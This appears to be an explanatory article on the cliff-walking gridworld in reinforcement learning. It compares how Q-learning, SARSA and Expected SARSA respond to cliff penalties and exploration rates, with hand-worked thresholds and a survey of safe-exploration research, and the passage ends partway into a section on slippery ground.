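# Short path or safe path: how cliff penalties in gridworlds shape what Q-learning and SARSA learn

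## Gridworlds, learned values and random exploration

A gridworld is a small grid of cells in which an agent moves one cell at a time and receives a numerical reward for each move. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error, use gridworlds to study learning rules on problems small enough to check by hand. In one version, a row of cells represents a cliff, and stepping into it brings a much larger penalty than an ordinary move. This is the standard small test of how a learning agent handles a rare, heavily penalized mistake. The route the agent learns depends partly on the size of the penalty, but also on the learning rule and the agent's occasional random moves.

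Gridworlds leave out nearly everything that makes real hazards hard to handle. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) defends them as a minimal check, because an algorithm that misbehaves in such a simple setting is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one. But good behaviour in a gridworld is only weak evidence that an algorithm will behave well in a larger environment.

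### A grid of five cells

A five-cell gridworld is enough to define the terms. Cells A, B and C are in a row, with a hole H below B and a goal G below C. Everything else is wall.

```
A  B  C
#  H  G
```

The agent starts each episode in A. In every cell it can try to move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Each move gives a reward of −1, except a move into the hole, which gives −10. Reaching the hole or the goal ends the episode.

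The state, s, is the cell the agent occupies. The action, a, is the move it picks, and the reward, r, is the number it receives in return. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, treats the calculation of rewards as part of the environment, outside the agent's control. The designer therefore chooses the penalty for a fall, and the agent learns about it only by falling. L is the size of this penalty, so L = 10 on this grid. The designer also chooses the reward of −1 for an ordinary move, which favors short paths because each extra step in a detour adds another −1.

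A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The policy "right in A, right in B, down in C" reaches the goal in three moves. Its return, the sum of the rewards in one episode, is −3. Some problems also use a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the same three moves have a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. The usual cliff grid has no discounting (γ = 1), and everything below also uses γ = 1 unless stated otherwise.

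An action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Suppose the agent is in B and will follow the three-move policy after its next action. Moving right leaves one more move to the goal, so Q(B,right) = −2. Moving up wastes a step against the wall, so its value is −3. Moving left uses one step and returns the agent to the start, so its value is −4. Moving down ends the episode, with a value of −10. These values depend on the policy, and all except the −10 would be lower if the agent moved at random after this first action.

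The agent begins without any of this. It keeps a table with one value estimate for each pair of state and action, starts the estimates at arbitrary numbers (often zero), and corrects one entry after each move. Methods that use such a table are called tabular; larger problems need a neural network or some other approximation. The greedy policy chooses the action with the highest current estimate in each state.

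### Random moves

An agent that always followed its table could settle on the first tolerable route and never find a better one, so it has to explore. The simplest common method is epsilon-greedy. With probability ε the agent picks at random from all the actions, including the highest-rated one, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimate.

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, give the resulting probabilities for m actions as ε/m for each non-greedy action and 1 − ε + ε/m for the greedy one. With four actions and ε = 0.1, each non-greedy action has probability 0.1/4 = 0.025, and the greedy action has 0.9 + 0.025 = 0.925. The total probability of a non-greedy action is therefore 7.5%, not 10%, because a quarter of the random draws select the greedy action.

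In B, once the agent has learned to go right, one of the three non-greedy moves leads into the hole, so each decision there ends in a fall with probability 0.025. This probability does not depend on the penalty L, because epsilon-greedy exploration depends only on which action ranks highest. A non-greedy move worth −10 is as likely as one worth −3.

Other exploration methods do take the estimated values into account. Boltzmann exploration, for example, gives each action a probability proportional to e raised to β times its estimated value, where β sets how strongly the agent favours actions with higher estimates. With β = 1 and the four values above, the chance of stepping down from B is about 1 in 4,500. But this protects the agent only once the table holds a low value for stepping into the hole. Leike and colleagues list both Boltzmann exploration and epsilon-greedy among the methods that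 do not guarantee safety.

### Two update rules

SARSA and Q-learning are two ways of correcting the table after a move. Each shifts the old estimate part of the way towards a target.

| Rule | Correction after one move |
|---|---|
| SARSA | Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ] |
| Q-learning | Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a) ] |

Here s is the state the agent has just left, a the action it took there, r the reward it received and s′ the state it reached. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The rules differ only in the value they give to s′. SARSA uses Q(s′,a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action is random. Q-learning uses the highest estimate among all actions b available in s′, whatever the agent does next. If s′ ends the episode, both rules set this value to zero.

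The two rules therefore treat the fall itself identically. Suppose Q(B,down) starts at 0 and α = 0.5. Under either rule, the first fall lowers the value to 0 + 0.5 × (−10 − 0) = −5, and a second lowers it to −7.5.

The Q-learning and SARSA updates differ one move earlier, on the step from A to B. Suppose the table already holds the values worked out above, with Q(A,right) = −3. Q-learning's target is −1 + (−2) = −3, so the value doesn't change. SARSA's target depends on the action the agent chooses next, at B. In 37 cases out of 40 the agent chooses "right", and the target is again −3. In one case out of 40 it chooses "down", which makes the target −1 + (−10) = −11 and lowers Q(A,right) from −3 to −7. Each later pass in which the agent chooses "right" at B halves the gap between Q(A,right) and −3.

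If the step size shrinks during learning, these jolts average out. Q-learning's estimate of Q(A,right) settles at −3. SARSA's settles at about −3.40, the exact value of moving right from A for an agent that keeps making random moves with ε = 0.1. A little over half of the 0.40 difference comes from falls and the rest from wasted steps. The difference doesn't affect the agent's decisions in the five-cell grid, which has only one route to the goal, but it can in grids that also have a longer, safer route.

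SARSA is called on-policy because it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including its random moves. Q-learning is called off-policy because it learns the value of the greedy policy while the agent follows a different one. When ε = 0, the agent's next action is always the highest-rated one, so the two updates are the same.

Singh and colleagues give a three-state example, with γ = 0.9, in which the best action changes depending on whether the agent keeps exploring. If the agent never explores, the first action is worth 75.8 and the second 74.9. If half of its actions are exploratory, the first is worth 58.6 and the second 58.8, because the first leads to a state where a random choice can lose a lot of reward. The differences are tiny, and Singh and colleagues built the example to make this point, but it does show that the best action can depend on how the agent will behave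 afterwards.

Leike and colleagues tested the same idea with Rainbow, an agent that estimates values with a neural network. On one of their grids, the agent can drink whisky worth 5 points on its way to a goal worth 50. Drinking raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so it moves mostly at random and takes far longer to reach the goal. With its usual Q-learning update, Rainbow drank the whisky, because Q-learning valued the state after drinking as though the agent would act greedily from then on. It learned to walk past the whisky after the researchers switched it to the SARSA update.

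The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* recommends SARSA for an agent that will keep exploring, and suggests Q-learning for one that will learn offline and then act without exploring. Both rules can converge on the values of the best possible policy. Q-learning does so if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. Singh and colleagues proved that SARSA does too if the, random moves also die away. For example, ε in each state can be set to c/n, where c is a constant below 1 and n is the number of visits to that state. If ε stays fixed at 0.1, SARSA's values continue to include the effects of random moves indefinitely.

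Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning in his Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989). The thesis presented learning as a step-by-step form of dynamic programming, a method for computing optimal policies when the problem is fully known in advance. It only sketched the convergence proof, and Watkins published a full one with Peter Dayan in 1992. Rummery and Niranjan described SARSA in a Cambridge engineering report (1994). They called it Modified Connectionist Q-Learning and tried it on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. Sutton introduced the present name in 1996, after the five items each update uses (state, action, reward, state, action). In *Turing Award 2025*, written after Barto and Sutton won the award, Watkins remarked that reinforcement learning supplies only half an algorithm and that controlling exploration is the other half.

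### Two meanings of "safe"

Someone who calls a trained agent safe may mean either that its final greedy policy avoids the hole or that the agent never entered the hole during training. Even in a five-cell gridworld, one of these can be true while the other is false.

Suppose every entry in the table starts at zero and the agent never moves at random. All rewards on the grid are negative, so any action the agent has tried in B has an estimate below zero, and the agent chooses an untried action, whose estimate is still zero. It therefore steps into the hole by its fourth decision in B at the latest. That one fall (which writes −5 into the table with α = 0.5) is enough to make the final greedy policy avoid the hole, but the agent needed an accident to learn this safe policy. Conversely, an outside safeguard that blocks every dangerous move may prevent all falls in training and leave the agent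 having learned nothing about the hazard when the safeguard is removed.

A fall in a simulation only lowers the agent's reward, but a fall may destroy a physical robot. That is why researchers came to treat safe exploration, which means learning by trial without unacceptable failures, as a problem of its own. Hans and colleagues were already working on it in 2008. They called a transition fatal if its reward fell below a set threshold, and an action unsafe if it led to a fatal transition. In 2012 García and Fernández, in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, asked how an agent could avoid or at least minimize the damage caused by its own exploration.

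Three years later, García and Fernández (2015) surveyed the wider field in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their definition of safe reinforcement learning covers constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", which allows both meanings. They sort the methods into those that change what the agent maximizes, for instance by giving bad outcomes extra weight, and those that change how it explores, through prior knowledge, a teacher's advice or a measure of risk. They note that most ordinary exploration methods ignore the risk of the actions they try.

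*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) then brought the problem to a broader audience as one of five it listed, while acknowledging that it was arguably the most studied of them. The paper noted that practical projects often get by with hard-coded protection, such as making a helicopter override its learned policy and climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. That works if the designers can foresee the few things that might go wrong, but the paper presented this as doubtful for a system running a power grid. It also suggested building a set of toy environments in which careless exploration leads to disaster.

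The 2017 gridworlds include one of this kind, in which a robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island to reach a goal, and entering the water ends the episode. At every step the agent also receives its distance from the nearest water, so it has the information it would need to stay dry from the outset. Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow and a second neural-network agent, A2C, for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. Neither algorithm had a mechanism for using the distance signal.

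## The textbook cliff walk: Q-learning takes the edge, SARSA takes the detour

In the cliff walk that Sutton and Barto present as Example 6.6 of their textbook, the agent has no distance signal like the one in the island grid, so it learns where the cliff is by falling off it. The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns, with the start S in the bottom left corner and the goal G in the bottom right. The ten cells between them are the cliff, marked C.

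```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .    top route: 17 steps
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .    middle route: 15 steps
.  .  .  .  .  X  Y  .  .  .  .  .    edge route: 13 steps
S  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  G
```

Every move gives −1, except a move into the cliff, which gives −100 and puts the agent back at S. Unlike in the five-cell grid, only reaching the goal ends an episode, so one episode can include several falls. There is no discounting, and the agent explores with ε = 0.1 under both learning rules. Sutton and Barto give no step size for this example. Replication code in the book *Numerical Computing with Python* uses α = 0.5, as do the calculations below unless otherwise noted.

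The edge route goes up one row, right 11 cells and down one row, which makes 13 steps. The middle route runs two rows above the cliff row and takes 15 steps, and the top route takes 17. Moves in this grid always go in the direction the agent chooses, so the only danger comes from the agent's own exploration. An agent that never moved at random could walk along the edge safely for a return of −13, compared with −15 on the middle route and −17 on the top route.

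### How often the agent falls

With ε = 0.1, an agent on the edge has a 2.5% chance of falling at each step, because only one of the four moves it can draw at random leads to a fall, as in cell B of the five-cell grid. People often mistake ε itself for the chance of falling and put it at 10%, as does *SARSA vs Q-Learning* (2025), a set of online study notes.

A 2.5% chance of falling per decision adds up over a whole crossing. The edge route passes through ten cells directly above the cliff, and the start cell is also dangerous because the cliff begins immediately to its right. The agent therefore makes 11 decisions where a random move could send it over the cliff, and the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.975¹¹, or about 24%. This ignores the small effect of other random moves, such as a step up that takes the agent away from the edge for a while. If the chance were 10% per decision,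 about 69% of attempts would end in a fall.

The top route still carries some risk, since the agent has to leave the start cell. After that, the agent can fall only if it makes at least two badly placed random moves, or at least three while it is crossing the top row.

### One fall under each rule

The cells X and Y in the diagram are neighbors in the row above the cliff. Suppose the agent has already learned the exact values for walking along the edge without random moves. The goal is six moves from Y, so Q(Y,right) = −6. Going up or left from Y adds two moves, so those actions are worth −8. Stepping down gives a reward of −100 and returns the agent to the start, 13 moves from the goal, so Q(Y,down) = −113. X is one move farther from the goal than Y, so Q(X,right) = −7, and going up or left from X is worth −9.

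Now the agent moves right from X to Y, and in Y it happens to draw "down".

| Step in the calculation | Q-learning | SARSA |
|---|---|---|
| Value given to Y | −6, for the best action | −113, for the action drawn |
| Target for Q(X,right) | −1 − 6 = −7 | −1 − 113 = −114 |
| New Q(X,right) | −7 + 0.5 × 0 = −7 | −7 + 0.5 × (−107) = −60.5 |
| Target for Q(Y,down), if the next move is "up" from S | −100 − 13 = −113 | −100 − 13 = −113 |

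Both agents fall and keep the same value for the fall itself. But in the SARSA agent's table, the value of moving right from X has dropped from −7 to −60.5, well below the −9 for going up. The next time this agent is in X, its greedy action will take it off the edge route, while the Q-learning agent will go right again.

Under Q-learning, the −113 stays in a single table entry. SARSA copies part of that penalty back to X, and from there it can spread to cells further back along the edge.

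SARSA needs more than one fall to pass the cliff penalty back to X. It updates Q(X,right) after the agent has chosen its action in Y, but before that action has produced a reward. If the agent has never stepped down from Y before, Q(Y,down) is still zero, so the update to Q(X,right) doesn't include the penalty. The first fall only changes Q(Y,down), from 0 to −56.5 if the start cell is valued at −13. The agent has to choose "down" in Y a second time before the penalty affects Q(X,right).

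### The better policy earns less during training

Sutton and Barto plot the return per episode over 500 episodes. They give the results only as a graph, in which SARSA appears to level off at around −25 and Q-learning at around −50. Q-learning has found the shorter route, but its agent does considerably worse while it is still exploring.

The size of the gap makes sense given the risk of a fall. If 24% of attempts along the edge end in a fall, and each fall sends the agent back for another attempt, the average episode contains 0.24/0.76, or about 0.32, falls. These falls lower the return by about 32 points. The 13 steps of the route, the wasted random moves and the steps repeated after a fall lower it by roughly another 16 or 17, to nearly −50. If the agent stopped exploring and followed the same table greedily, its return would be −13.

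The graph alone is weak evidence. The curves in an earlier version, reproduced in McGill University's *Lecture 10*, come from a single run, smoothed by averaging ten successive episodes, according to the caption there. But the result is easy to reproduce. Weatherwax (2005) ran SARSA for 10,000 episodes and found that the greedy route stayed as far from the cliff as the grid allows. Q-learning, which Weatherwax ran for ten million episodes, followed the edge.

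Weatherwax also noticed that Q-learning's policy looked strange in parts of the grid the agent rarely visited, because the estimates there were based on little experience. Weatherwax considered this harmless, since the agent hardly ever goes there. That seems right for this grid, but the strange policy would matter more if something other than the agent's own choices could push the agent off its route.

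### Expected SARSA

SARSA's estimate of Q(X,right) depends heavily on which action the agent happens to draw at Y. Usually the agent goes right again and the target is −7, but occasionally it draws "down" and the target is −114. A small step size averages out these targets but slows learning.

Van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues (2009), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa*, studied a rule that does the averaging within each update. Expected SARSA values the next state by all of its actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one:

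Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ Σ_b π(b|s′) Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a) ]

Here π(b|s′) is the probability that the agent takes action b in state s′. With ε = 0.1, this is 0.925 for the greedy action and 0.025 for each of the others. The value of Y is therefore

0.925 × (−6) + 0.025 × (−8 − 8 − 113) = −8.775,

and the target for Q(X,right) is −9.775. This is exactly what SARSA's targets average to, but Expected SARSA uses it every time, whether or not the agent falls. The same calculation for going up from X gives a target of −9.1. With α = 1, one update of each entry is then enough to make going up look better than continuing along the edge.

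If π is the greedy policy, the formula puts all the weight on the best action, and Expected SARSA becomes Q-learning. The two methods therefore differ on the cliff only in which policy's probabilities they use in the sum.

Van Seijen and colleagues proved that Expected SARSA converges under the same conditions as SARSA. They then compared it with SARSA and Q-learning on the cliff grid, with ε = 0.1 and step sizes from 0.1 to 1. They measured early performance as the average return over the first 100 episodes, averaged over 50,000 runs, and long-run performance over 100,000 episodes and 10 runs. Expected SARSA did better than both at every step size, and these results are much stronger evidence than one learning curve.

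Over the first 100 episodes, Expected SARSA did best with α = 1, where each update replaces the old estimate with the new target. This would normally be risky, but it works here because moves on this grid always have the same result, so the target has no random variation for a given table of values and policy.

SARSA did best early on with a smaller step size, as van Seijen and colleagues expected. They were more surprised that Q-learning did too, because its targets on this grid contain no randomness. Their explanation is that Q-learning first learns routes that detour away from the cliff, then gradually shortens them until they run along the edge. As the greedy route gets shorter, the exploring agent becomes more likely to fall. A step size slightly below 1 still gets the agent to the goal quickly but delays its arrival at the edge, which slightly raises its return over those 100 episodes.

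Over 100,000 episodes, the step size made no difference to the average return of Q-learning or Expected SARSA. Both had converged long before the end. SARSA came close to Expected SARSA only at α = 0.1. At large step sizes, SARSA's average return over 100,000 episodes was worse than over the first 100, because its value estimates diverged, drifting further and further from the true values. The agent at first improved on its initial random behavior, then got worse.

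Van Seijen and colleagues don't explain why the values diverge. One plausible reason is a feedback loop through the start cell. With a step size near 1, one unlucky draw can make a good action look 100 points worse than it is. The agent then mostly avoids that action, so it is slow to correct the mistake. If this lowers the value of the start cell, it also lowers the target for the next fall, which is −100 plus the value of starting again. Without discounting, there is no fixed limit to how low the estimates can go.

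SARSA learns the safe route reliably with a small step size, but this makes it slow at first. With a large one, it may not keep a good route at all. *Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA* (2026) reports a higher limit on a cliff task, where the performance of standard Q-learning and SARSA dropped sharply only beyond a step size of about 1. Modified versions remained stable up to 2. Those experiments compared performance after 3,000 iterations and used a different exploration method for SARSA, so they don't contradict the divergence that van Seijen and colleagues found over 100,000 episodes.

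### Reducing exploration removes the difference

Sutton and Barto add that if ε were gradually reduced, both methods would converge to the optimal policy, which here is the edge route. As random moves become rarer, a fall from Y becomes less likely, and SARSA's value for walking along the edge approaches Q-learning's. At ε = 0.01, for example, the chance of stepping off from any one cell is 0.25%. With the values above, the average target for Q(X,right) is about −7.28, compared with −9.775 at ε = 0.1 and −7 with no exploration.

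*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also uses the cliff to show how exploration affects what SARSA learns. SARSA reaches the optimal values only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, even as the probability of a random move falls to zero.

This is why the reduction has to be gradual. Suppose someone trains a SARSA agent at ε = 0.1 until it takes the detour, and then switches exploration off. The agent will keep taking the detour, even though the edge is now safe for it. It learned its low estimates for the edge while it was still making random moves, and even if it continues to learn, it can't correct them without visiting the edge. With a slower reduction, the agent still visits the edge occasionally while falls become rarer, so it has time to correct its estimates.

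The detour can be the best route for an agent that never stops exploring. Singh and colleagues proved that with a fixed ε and a suitably shrinking step size, SARSA converges to the best policy for an agent that has to make those random moves. Q-learning in general does not converge to that policy. The proof assumes a discount factor below 1, so it doesn't cover the undiscounted cliff grid, but experiments on that grid fit the same pattern.

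They also pointed out an oddity in their own result. The values converge only if the step size shrinks towards zero, so the agent eventually keeps making exploratory moves that it can't learn from. On the cliff, it would keep losing reward to random moves that no longer had a purpose.

### What SARSA's caution responds to

Zhong, in *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem*, calls SARSA "a conservative algorithm" because it tends to choose a path away from the cliff. The description fits SARSA's route in the standard experiment, but it is misleading if it suggests that SARSA avoids risk in general.

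SARSA estimates the average return, just as Q-learning does, and counts a fall only as −100 plus the extra steps after returning to the start. It learns the detour because an agent that moves at random one time in ten averages about −25 there and about −50 along the edge. If a route with occasional falls had the same average return as a route with none, SARSA would value them equally. A risk-averse agent would choose the route without falls, and might accept a somewhat lower average return to do so.

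Q-learning isn't reckless, because the greedy policy whose value it learns never falls off the cliff on this grid. But the agent follows a different policy during training. According to *13.7 On-Policy Learning*, a textbook section on SARSA, ignoring what the agent actually does can be dangerous when there are large negative rewards.

Singh and colleagues credit Sutton and Barto, along with John's *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal* (1994), with identifying this interaction between exploration and the best action. Because of it, the detour depends on both the amount of random movement and the penalty, and changing either can change the route. The detour is therefore poor evidence of how a SARSA agent would behave with a different ε, or of how much it would give up to avoid a fall.

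## How large a penalty moves the route: a worked calculation

The textbook example uses a penalty L of 100 and an exploration rate ε of 0.1, but the same arithmetic works for other values. The route Q-learning finally learns does not depend on L, while the route SARSA learns depends on both L and ε. At ε = 0.1, a penalty of about 3 is enough to make the edge a bad route under SARSA. The thresholds below are hand-worked estimates for the standard 4 × 12 grid, where a fall returns the agent to the start. They would differ on a grid where a fall ends the episode.

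### Q-learning learns the same route at any penalty

In the cell Y from the earlier example, going right is worth −6 and stepping off the cliff is worth −L − 13, which is −14 when L = 1 and −1,000,013 when L = 1,000,000. Both values are worse than that of every other action in Y, and Q-learning passes back only the value of the best action. The penalty therefore appears only in the 11 table entries for stepping off the cliff (one for the start cell and one for each of the ten cells above the cliff).

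This holds as long as the penalty for a fall is at least as large as the penalty for an ordinary move. If L were 0, moving right from the start would leave the agent where it was with no penalty, so it would tie with going up. Any penalty above zero breaks the tie, and raising it further doesn't change the route.

The exploration rate makes no difference either, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. An experiment in *Temporal Second Difference Traces* (2011) fits this. It used a cliff grid with a penalty of 20, a goal reward of 20 and ε = 0.3, so the agent moved at random far more often than in the textbook example. Q-learning ended with an optimal policy in all 1,470 runs (30 from each of 49 initial conditions).

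Two variants of Q-learning, Watkins' Q(1) and Optimistic Q(1), did much worse in the same experiment, finding optimal policies in only 360 and 289 of the 1,470 cases. Both use eligibility traces, which pass each correction back to earlier moves as well as the latest one. Trace methods did converge reliably with a weaker trace setting of about 0.2.

The agent still has to fall to learn any of this. As in the five-cell grid, untried actions look best when the table starts at zero. However large the penalty, the agent must fall at least 11 times before it settles on the edge route, at least once from the start and at least once from each of the ten cells above the cliff.

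### What a larger penalty costs during training

After the agent has learned the edge route, it keeps falling because of its random moves. At ε = 0.1 it falls about 0.32 times per episode, as worked out earlier. Its steps cost roughly another 16.5 points, so its average return is approximately

−16.5 − 0.32 × L.

This gives about −17 for L = 1, −49 for L = 100 and −320,000 for L = 1,000,000. If the agent stops exploring, its return is −13 in all three cases.

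The estimate for L = 100 agrees with the textbook curve, but a single run is a noisy check. The number of falls varies so much between episodes that the return has a standard deviation of about 65 points. Averaging ten successive episodes gives a standard error of about 20 points, and averaging several hundred reduces it to about 3.

Raising ε increases the number of falls more than proportionally, because each fall sends the agent back for another risky crossing. The same calculation gives about 0.03 falls per episode at ε = 0.01, 0.76 at ε = 0.2 and 1.36 at ε = 0.3. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) shows the effect in simulation, where Q-learning agents with ε set to 0, 0.1 and 0.2 on a cliff grid earned lower rewards the more they explored. At ε = 0.3, a Q-learning agent still learned a path directly above the cliff, while a SARSA agent learned one farther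 away.

*Intelligent Systems (AI-2)* (2021), a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, recommends Q-learning with entirely random moves (ε = 1) for an agent that is not yet deployed. This makes sense in a simulator, where the agent can fall thousands of times and the falls don't matter, but it would be a terrible idea on a physical cliff.

### The best policy for an agent that keeps exploring

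SARSA's route depends on L. With a fixed ε, SARSA tends toward the best policy among those that keep making random moves, as Singh and colleagues proved for discounted problems.

Sutton and Barto explain this kind of optimum by moving the randomness into the environment. Imagine an agent that always picks its preferred action, in a grid that replaces the action with a random one with probability ε. The best the agent can do in this modified grid is exactly the best an exploring agent can do in the original. With four actions, the value of each cell under the best policy satisfies

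v(s) = (1 − ε) max_a q(s,a) + (ε/4) Σ_a q(s,a),

where q(s,a) is the expected reward for action a plus the value of the cell it leads to. The first term covers the moves the agent chooses and the second covers the random ones. The right-hand side is the same weighted average that Expected SARSA uses, applied to exact values instead of estimates.

Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018) call the modified problem a surrogate in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*. They also prove that once an agent has the best policy for a given ε, following that policy with less exploration never lowers the return. An agent that has learned a detour can therefore do better by switching exploration off.

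### When SARSA leaves the edge

The middle route is two steps longer than the edge route. Whether it gives a higher return depends on how much reward the agent expects to lose to falls along the edge.

The edge route passes through ten cells directly above the cliff, and in each of them the agent draws "down" with probability ε/4. The start cell carries the same risk on both routes, so it doesn't affect the comparison. A fall reduces the return by L plus the number of steps of progress the agent loses by going back to the start. Compared with continuing to the right, the agent loses 2 steps from the first of the ten cells and 11 from the last, or 6.5 on average. A random "down" on the middle route also wastes about two steps, because the agent has to climb back. A random "down" on the edge route therefore reduces the return by about L + 4.5 more than one on the middle route, which rounds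 to L + 5.

Over ten cells, the expected extra loss is

10 × (ε/4) × (L + 5) = 2.5 ε (L + 5).

The two routes are equally good when this equals the two extra steps, which gives a critical exploration rate of

ε ≈ 0.8/(L + 5).

Above this rate the best policy takes the middle route, and below it the best policy walks along the edge.

| Penalty L | Estimated critical ε | Random draws at that rate |
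|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1 move in 20 |
| 100 | 0.0076 | 1 move in 130 |
| 1,000 | 0.0008 | 1 move in 1,250 |

With L = 100, the route switches when the chance of falling from those ten cells during one crossing reaches about 2%, because the penalty for a fall is roughly 50 times the penalty for the detour's two extra steps.

The formula ignores repeated falls in an episode, falls from the middle route, and most of the steps lost to random moves up or left. It also uses the average lost progress instead of treating each cell separately. These approximations are good for small ε but get rougher as ε grows, so the figure for L = 10 is the least certain of the three.

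For a fixed ε, the same formula gives a penalty of about 0.8/ε − 5 as the point where the route moves. At ε = 0.1 this is 3. An approximate cell-by-cell solution of the full equation for v(s) also gives a switch at about 3. The textbook penalty is therefore more than 30 times the size needed to make the edge a bad choice for an exploring agent.

The best action can also differ between cells on the edge. The detour adds two steps whether the agent takes it from the start or from X, halfway along, but it avoids all ten risky cells from the start and only the remaining five from X. The critical ε for turning up from X is therefore about twice as high, or 0.015 at L = 100. With ε = 0.01, the best policy takes the middle route from the start, but an agent that ends up in X should continue along the edge.

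UBC gives another example in which the routes differ, on a six-cell grid with a penalty of 100 for hitting one wall. With 20% random moves, Q-learning learned the quick route past that wall and SARSA learned a longer one. After 40 million iterations, the estimated value of the first move was 19.1 for Q-learning and 6.8 for SARSA. This difference overstates the reward lost by taking the longer route, since only SARSA's figure includes losses from exploration.

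### The second switch, from the middle to the top

An agent on the middle route falls only if it makes two badly placed random moves close together. The simplest case is two "down" moves in a row, with probability (ε/4)² at each cell. The top route, another two steps longer, nearly eliminates this risk. Ignoring lost progress, the two routes are equally good when

10 × (ε/4)² × L = 2, or L ≈ 3.2/ε².

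This gives a penalty of about 320 at ε = 0.1 and about 32,000 at ε = 0.01. Reducing ε by a factor of 10 raises the penalty needed for the second switch by a factor of 100.

The true figure at ε = 0.1 is probably somewhat lower, because random moves waste fewer steps on the top route. A random "up" there hits the wall and wastes one step instead of two, and a random "down" wastes little because the agent has to come down eventually. Including these effects cell by cell lowers the estimate to roughly 260.

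The next table gives estimates for ε = 0.1. The last column is also the average return during training of a Q-learning agent that has learned the edge route.

| Penalty L | Best route while exploring | Average return on that route | Average return on the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edge | −17 | −17 |
| 10 | Middle | −17.5 | −20 |
| 100 | Middle | −21 | −49 |
| 1,000 | Top | −48 | −340 |
| 1,000,000 | Top | −29,000 | −320,000 |

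Raising the penalty from about 3 to 260 leaves the best route unchanged. Above 260, the route already follows the top row, so a larger penalty can't move it any higher. It still lowers the average return, mainly because of random steps off the cliff from the start cell, which cause about 0.027 falls per episode. A larger penalty can't reduce these falls, so the designer would have to reduce exploration in the start cell or block the move.

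### Why the textbook route is so high

By these estimates, the middle route is best for the textbook's settings. But Sutton and Barto draw SARSA's path high on the grid, and the greedy route in Weatherwax's replication stayed as far from the cliff as possible.

The simplest explanation is that the two routes are nearly tied. At L = 100 and ε = 0.1, the middle route averages about −20.7 and the top route about −21.5. SARSA's estimates would have to be very accurate to reflect a difference of less than one point, and a single unlucky draw can change one of them by more than 50.

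A large constant step size makes this harder. In *A Distributional Analysis of Sampling-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Amortila, Precup and colleagues (2020) showed that when the step size never shrinks, the estimates of methods such as SARSA settle into a stable spread instead of converging to single numbers. Smaller step sizes give a narrower spread. Their proof needs a discount factor below 1, so it does not cover the cliff grid. On that grid, van Seijen and colleagues found that SARSA's values diverged at large step sizes.

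The agent's response to noise might favor the top route over the middle one, even though noise alone would not obviously do so. If an unlucky sequence makes the middle route look worse than it is, the agent moves up and rarely returns to correct the mistake, whereas it keeps using a route that looks too good and soon discovers the error. Errors that make the agent more cautious therefore tend to last longer. The middle row is also more exposed to them because it is one random move away from the cells where the agent can fall.

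This explanation is plausible but not established. Weatherwax doesn't report the step size used in the replication, and the code (Weatherwax, 2007) takes it as an input. Running SARSA with a small step size, or Expected SARSA, on the same grid for long enough to converge would test the explanation directly. If sampling noise is the cause, both should settle on the middle route at L = 100 and move to the top only when the penalty reaches a few hundred.

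### When the best policy is to stay put

If an agent makes random moves often enough, its best policy may be to give up on the goal. Shani and colleagues built a version of the cliff grid, called T-Cliff-Walking, in which the agent must go through a narrow passage to reach the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, a fall gives −1 and ends the episode, and a few cells near the beginning give a tiny reward. At ε = 0.3, random moves make the passage so dangerous that the best policy is to stay on the near side.

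The researchers fixed this by lowering ε to 0.1 in the passage and the two cells around it while leaving it at 0.3 elsewhere. This helped their exploration-aware algorithms but not ordinary Q-learning. However, someone has to know where the dangerous cells are before training starts.

Shani and colleagues also proved a limit on how much return an agent can lose by learning the best policy for a fixed ε and continuing to explore. If it computes the values exactly, the loss is at most

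ε × D/(1 − γ),

where D is the largest expected loss from making one random move and then acting optimally. On a cliff grid D grows with L, so the limit depends on the product of the exploration rate and the penalty, much like the break-even formula. It is very loose here, though. With ε = 0.1, L = 100 and γ = 0.99, D is about 28 and the limit is about 285 points, while the actual loss on the textbook grid is only about 8. Most of the grid is far less dangerous than its worst cell, and the agent can choose a route that avoids most of the danger.

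## When the ground itself is slippery: choosing a penalty that makes the best policy safe

On the textbook grid, only the agent's own exploration causes falls. Suppose instead that the ground is slippery. With slip probability σ, the grid replaces the agent's move with one drawn at random from all four, so even an agent that never explores can fall. The best policy therefore depends on the penalty L, and Q-learning also learns a path away from the edge if L is large enough.

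Slippery ground changes where the table records a fall. Suppose the agent is in cell Y, above the cliff, and chooses "right" but slips and falls. The penalty goes into the entry for "right" because the agent chose that action. With L = 100 and α = 0.5, Q(Y,right) drops from −6 to −6 + 0.5 × (−113 + 6) = −59.5, and going up, at −8, becomes the best action in Y. On firm ground, Q-learning recorded every fall from Y under "down", where it had no effect on the route.

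At this step size a single slip distorts the estimate, so Q-learning now needs a small or shrinking step size, as SARSA did.

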